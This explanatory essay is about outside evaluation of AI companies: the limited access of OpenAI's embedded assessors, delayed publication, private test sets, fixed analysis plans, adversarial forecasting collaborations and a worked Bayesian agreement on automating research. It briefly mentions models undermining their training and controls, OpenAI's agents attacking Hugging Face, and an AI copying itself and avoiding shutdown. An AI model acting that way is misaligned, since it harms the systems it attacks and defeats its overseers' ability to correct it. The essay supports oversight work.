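OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, the company announced four "embedded assessors". Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their own terms.

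| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' training and controls | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, partly to monitor training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
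| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI reviews and approves the staff who take part. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

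Assessors also need time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They got six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's six people will have four months, which should help.

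All four of these assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so none will produce an independent figure for OpenAI's pace of progress to compare with METR's figure for Anthropic. Transluce's comes closest to being useful for measuring progress because it may show how far OpenAI's internal tests can be trusted, but its published results will cover only models the public already has.

In September, OpenAI asked outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw, but it makes a capability measurement out of date. If time horizons double every four months, one published four months late is half the current one.

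The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so no developer pays its staff, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary. Access can still be good in practice. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the candidates for release, according to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). But in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it includes outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", so a reader of those documents alone cannot tell which findings are missing.

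Publishing the terms of access in a standard form would be an improvement that takes little effort. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes two standards that METR staff helped write. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and STREAM covers what companies should disclose about their own tests, so far mainly those on chemical and biological weapons. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI and also list what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

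METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest of these, because the company cannot block an unwelcome finding and METR can object to redactions. But Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluator, and no company has to offer the same terms as its rivals. Results from two companies are hard to compare if one evaluator had free access to the company and the other was limited to six weeks and a list of approved employees.

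### Private tasks, fixed plans and published results

Even a tester whom everyone trusts can produce a result that others cannot check. The tester can design and report the test in ways that leave readers with less to take on trust.

Private test sets, such as most of FrontierMath's Tier 4, protect against contamination and make it harder for a developer to train towards particular questions, but they also leave fewer people able to find mistakes. Epoch AI would probably have learned of the errors in Tier 4 sooner if hundreds of mathematicians had been able to read the problems. Testing also makes the questions less private, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every question the tester sends. The tester therefore needs either a promise that the developer will delete the questions or a new set for each round.

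An analysis plan fixed before anyone sees the results specifies which tasks count, how many attempts each model gets, how to treat cheating and which calculation produces the headline figure. Without a plan, an analyst can try several reasonable methods and unconsciously favour the one with the most interesting answer. If ten independent methods each have a 5% chance of showing an acceleration that did not happen, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real methods overlap, so the true chance is lower, but the choice of method can still matter a great deal, as it did for METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration.

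A plan fixed in advance can't adapt to problems that testers discover later. For example, nobody who wrote one in 2024 would have thought to exclude solutions that a model copied from a project's commit history. Testers can handle this by publishing the planned result first, then a corrected one with the reason for each change.

Publishing the results for every task, including the human results, lets other people redo the analysis. Nguyen and Fithian needed task-level results to find the flat stretch in METR's curve. ErnestScribbler lacked the human results.

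If testers publish the tasks along with the results, developers can train on them. Testers can keep the tasks private by publishing only a pass or fail for each numbered task, but then readers cannot see whether the model or a flawed task caused a failure. As a compromise, testers can retire and publish part of the test after each round. Suppose a test starts with 300 tasks and its owners publish 100 a year without replacing them. At a score of 50%, the margin of error grows from ±5.7 points in the first year to ±6.9 in the second and ±9.8 in the third. To keep the margin steady, somebody has to pay for 100 new tasks every year and check that they are as hard as the old ones.

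### Looking for a question that would change minds

These measures help establish that a result is accurate, but people can accept a result and still disagree about what it means. Two forecasters have a crux question when they expect different answers to it and the answer would change at least one forecaster's mind. Looking for such questions together is a form of adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views design a study together.

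The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. Its paper, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes two groups. The concerned group, made up of experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance.

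The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated how each possible answer would change their forecasts. By those estimates, learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about 1 percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

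This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a good test will end the argument. The researchers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other. The disagreement seemed more about the decades after 2030 and about how the world works in general, such as how quickly people respond to a growing danger. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also calls the sceptics' long-run worry a striking finding.

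The 5% figure comes from a small group whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose because they disagreed, and it depends on participants' guesses about how they would change their minds. The institute has published the code and each participant's conditional forecasts, under an alias, in *adversarial-collab*, so anyone can recalculate the figure.

Forecasters of AI progress have an easier problem than the forecasters in the 2023 project did. In that project, a finding about AI's abilities before 2030 had to shift a forecast about extinction by 2100, and many things could happen in between. A test of AI agents in 2027 is much closer to a forecast that AI will automate AI research by 2029.

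### How far a result should move two forecasters

Suppose Ana gives a 70% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2029 and Ben gives 20%. Bayes' rule shows how each should respond to a test result. It is simplest with odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if automation is coming ÷ chance of the result if it isn't)

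Ana's odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, and Ben's are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

Ana and Ben first consider a benchmark that the best models have nearly maxed out. Both give it a 95% chance of saturating within a year if automation is coming and a 90% chance if it isn't. When it saturates, their odds are multiplied by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so Ana moves from 70% to 71% and Ben from 20% to 21%. They learn almost nothing about automation because they expected the benchmark to saturate either way.

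Next they consider a random sample of real research tasks. Both think agents have an 80% chance of a high success rate on it if automation is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. High success multiplies their odds by 4, which takes Ana to 90% and Ben to 50%. Low success divides their odds by 4, which takes Ana to 37% and Ben to 6%.

The sampled tasks are a crux question. Ana's numbers imply a 62% chance of high success (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%), while Ben's imply 32%. Both gave the benchmark more than a 90% chance of saturating. On average, the sampled tasks should narrow the 50-point gap between them by 13 to 16 points, depending on whose probabilities we use to weight the possible results. The benchmark should narrow it by less than half a point.

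Both also have a reason to agree to the test, because each expects it to bring the other's forecast closer to their own. On average, Ana expects the test to raise Ben's forecast from 20% to about 33%, and Ben expects it to lower Ana's from 70% to about 54%. Neither expects their own forecast to change on average, since the possible rises and falls cancel out.

All of this assumes that Ana and Ben agree on the 80% and the 20%, and forecasters in the real dispute usually don't. Ben might say that agents could do well on sampled tasks and still be nowhere near automating research, because people would still have to choose which problems are worth the effort. Ben would then put the chance of high success without automation at 60% instead of 20%. Ana might put the chance of high success at only 50% instead of 80%, even if automation is coming, because the company could set the agents up badly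 or their abilities could arrive only in the final year.

| Forecaster | Chance of high success if automation is coming / if it isn't | Before | After high success | After low success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% / 20% | 70% | 90% | 37% |
| Ana, doubting the test | 50% / 20% | 70% | 85% | 59% |
| Ben | 80% / 20% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Ben, doubting the test | 80% / 60% | 20% | 25% | 11% |

If Ben doubts the test and Ana doesn't, high success raises Ana's estimate to 90% but Ben's to only 25%. The gap grows from 50 points to 65, although both did the arithmetic correctly. More data of the same kind would not soon bring their estimates together, because they disagree about how strongly the test is connected with automation. The two camps in *Asterisk* disagreed in much the same way.

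But with the new numbers, Ben's own probability of high success rises to 64%, slightly above Ana's 62%. He would struggle to claim consistently both that agents will probably fail on real tasks and that their success would mean little because it is likely anyway. If Ben mentions the 60% only after the agents have succeeded, Ana can reasonably suspect an excuse. Both should therefore write down their likelihoods and reasons before the test.

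The forecasters can also use these reasons to improve the test. Ben's objection is about choosing problems, so they could add tasks in which the agent has to decide what to investigate. If Ben then lowers the 60% to 30%, a high success rate would move Ben's forecast to 40% instead of 25%.

They could also look at work that companies have already handed over to AI. Ben's doubt would look stronger if agents did well on sampled tasks in, say, software testing several years before companies stopped assigning that work to people, and weaker if the gap was only months. This is only indirect evidence, because research as a whole may be harder to hand over than any one part of it.

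### A specimen agreement

An agreement between Ana and Ben has to be specific enough that neither can reinterpret it later. It might read as follows:

| Term | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Claim in dispute | By 31 December 2029, AI agents choose, run and write up most research projects at a leading AI company without human direction |
| Task sample | An outside evaluator randomly draws 150 tasks that research staff at one company did or delegated in June 2027, each of which would take an experienced colleague 4 to 40 hours. In 50 of them, the work includes deciding what to investigate |
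| Conditions | The company's best model, with the scaffold its staff use, gets one attempt at each task and no help after the original request. It sees the company's files as they stood before the work began |
| Judges | Three researchers assess each piece of work, one named by Ana, one by Ben and one by the evaluator. They also receive 50 pieces of human work and do not know which is which. Two votes decide |
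| Success rate | High success means that the judges accept the agents' work on at least 90 tasks (60%) |
| Date | The evaluator publishes the result for every task by 31 December 2027 |
| If success is high | Ben raises the forecast to at least 50% and accepts that agents can do most research tasks of up to a week unaided |
| If it isn't | Ana lowers the forecast to 37% or less and accepts that benchmark scores have run ahead of research ability |
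| Void if | The company withholds more than 10 tasks or their results |

With 150 tasks, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ±8 points. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would reach the 60% threshold about once in a hundred tests, but one with a true rate of 60% would reach it only about half the time. With a sharp threshold, a single task can also decide who concedes. Ana and Ben could avoid this by writing down likelihoods for each range of scores, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and using the formula to calculate how much to concede.

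The random draw matters most because it stops the company from picking tasks its agents do well and Ben from picking vague or impossible ones. The sample includes work that staff did themselves, so it covers jobs that nobody trusts an agent with yet, which are missing from OpenAI's records of delegated tasks. The human work also shows how strict the judges are. If they accept only 65% of it, agents with a 60% acceptance rate are close to the human standard.

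The test would take a lot of time. If three judges each spend an hour on each of 200 pieces, judging takes 600 hours. Producing the human work could take about another 600, unless the company already has it.

The test limits how many tasks can be withheld because redactions can change the result. Withholding 10 of 150 tasks could move the score by almost 7 points. To meet the deadline, the evaluator needs the right to publish results about unreleased models, which Transluce doesn't have at OpenAI. METR's access at Anthropic is the closest to what the test requires, but Anthropic would still have to let METR draw tasks from its researchers' everyday work and publish the result for each one. An evaluator without those rights could run the same test at a university laboratory or an open-source project, where anyone could inspect the tasks. But Ben could object that success there is weaker evidence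 about research at a leading AI company, and the forecasters would have to agree on new likelihoods.
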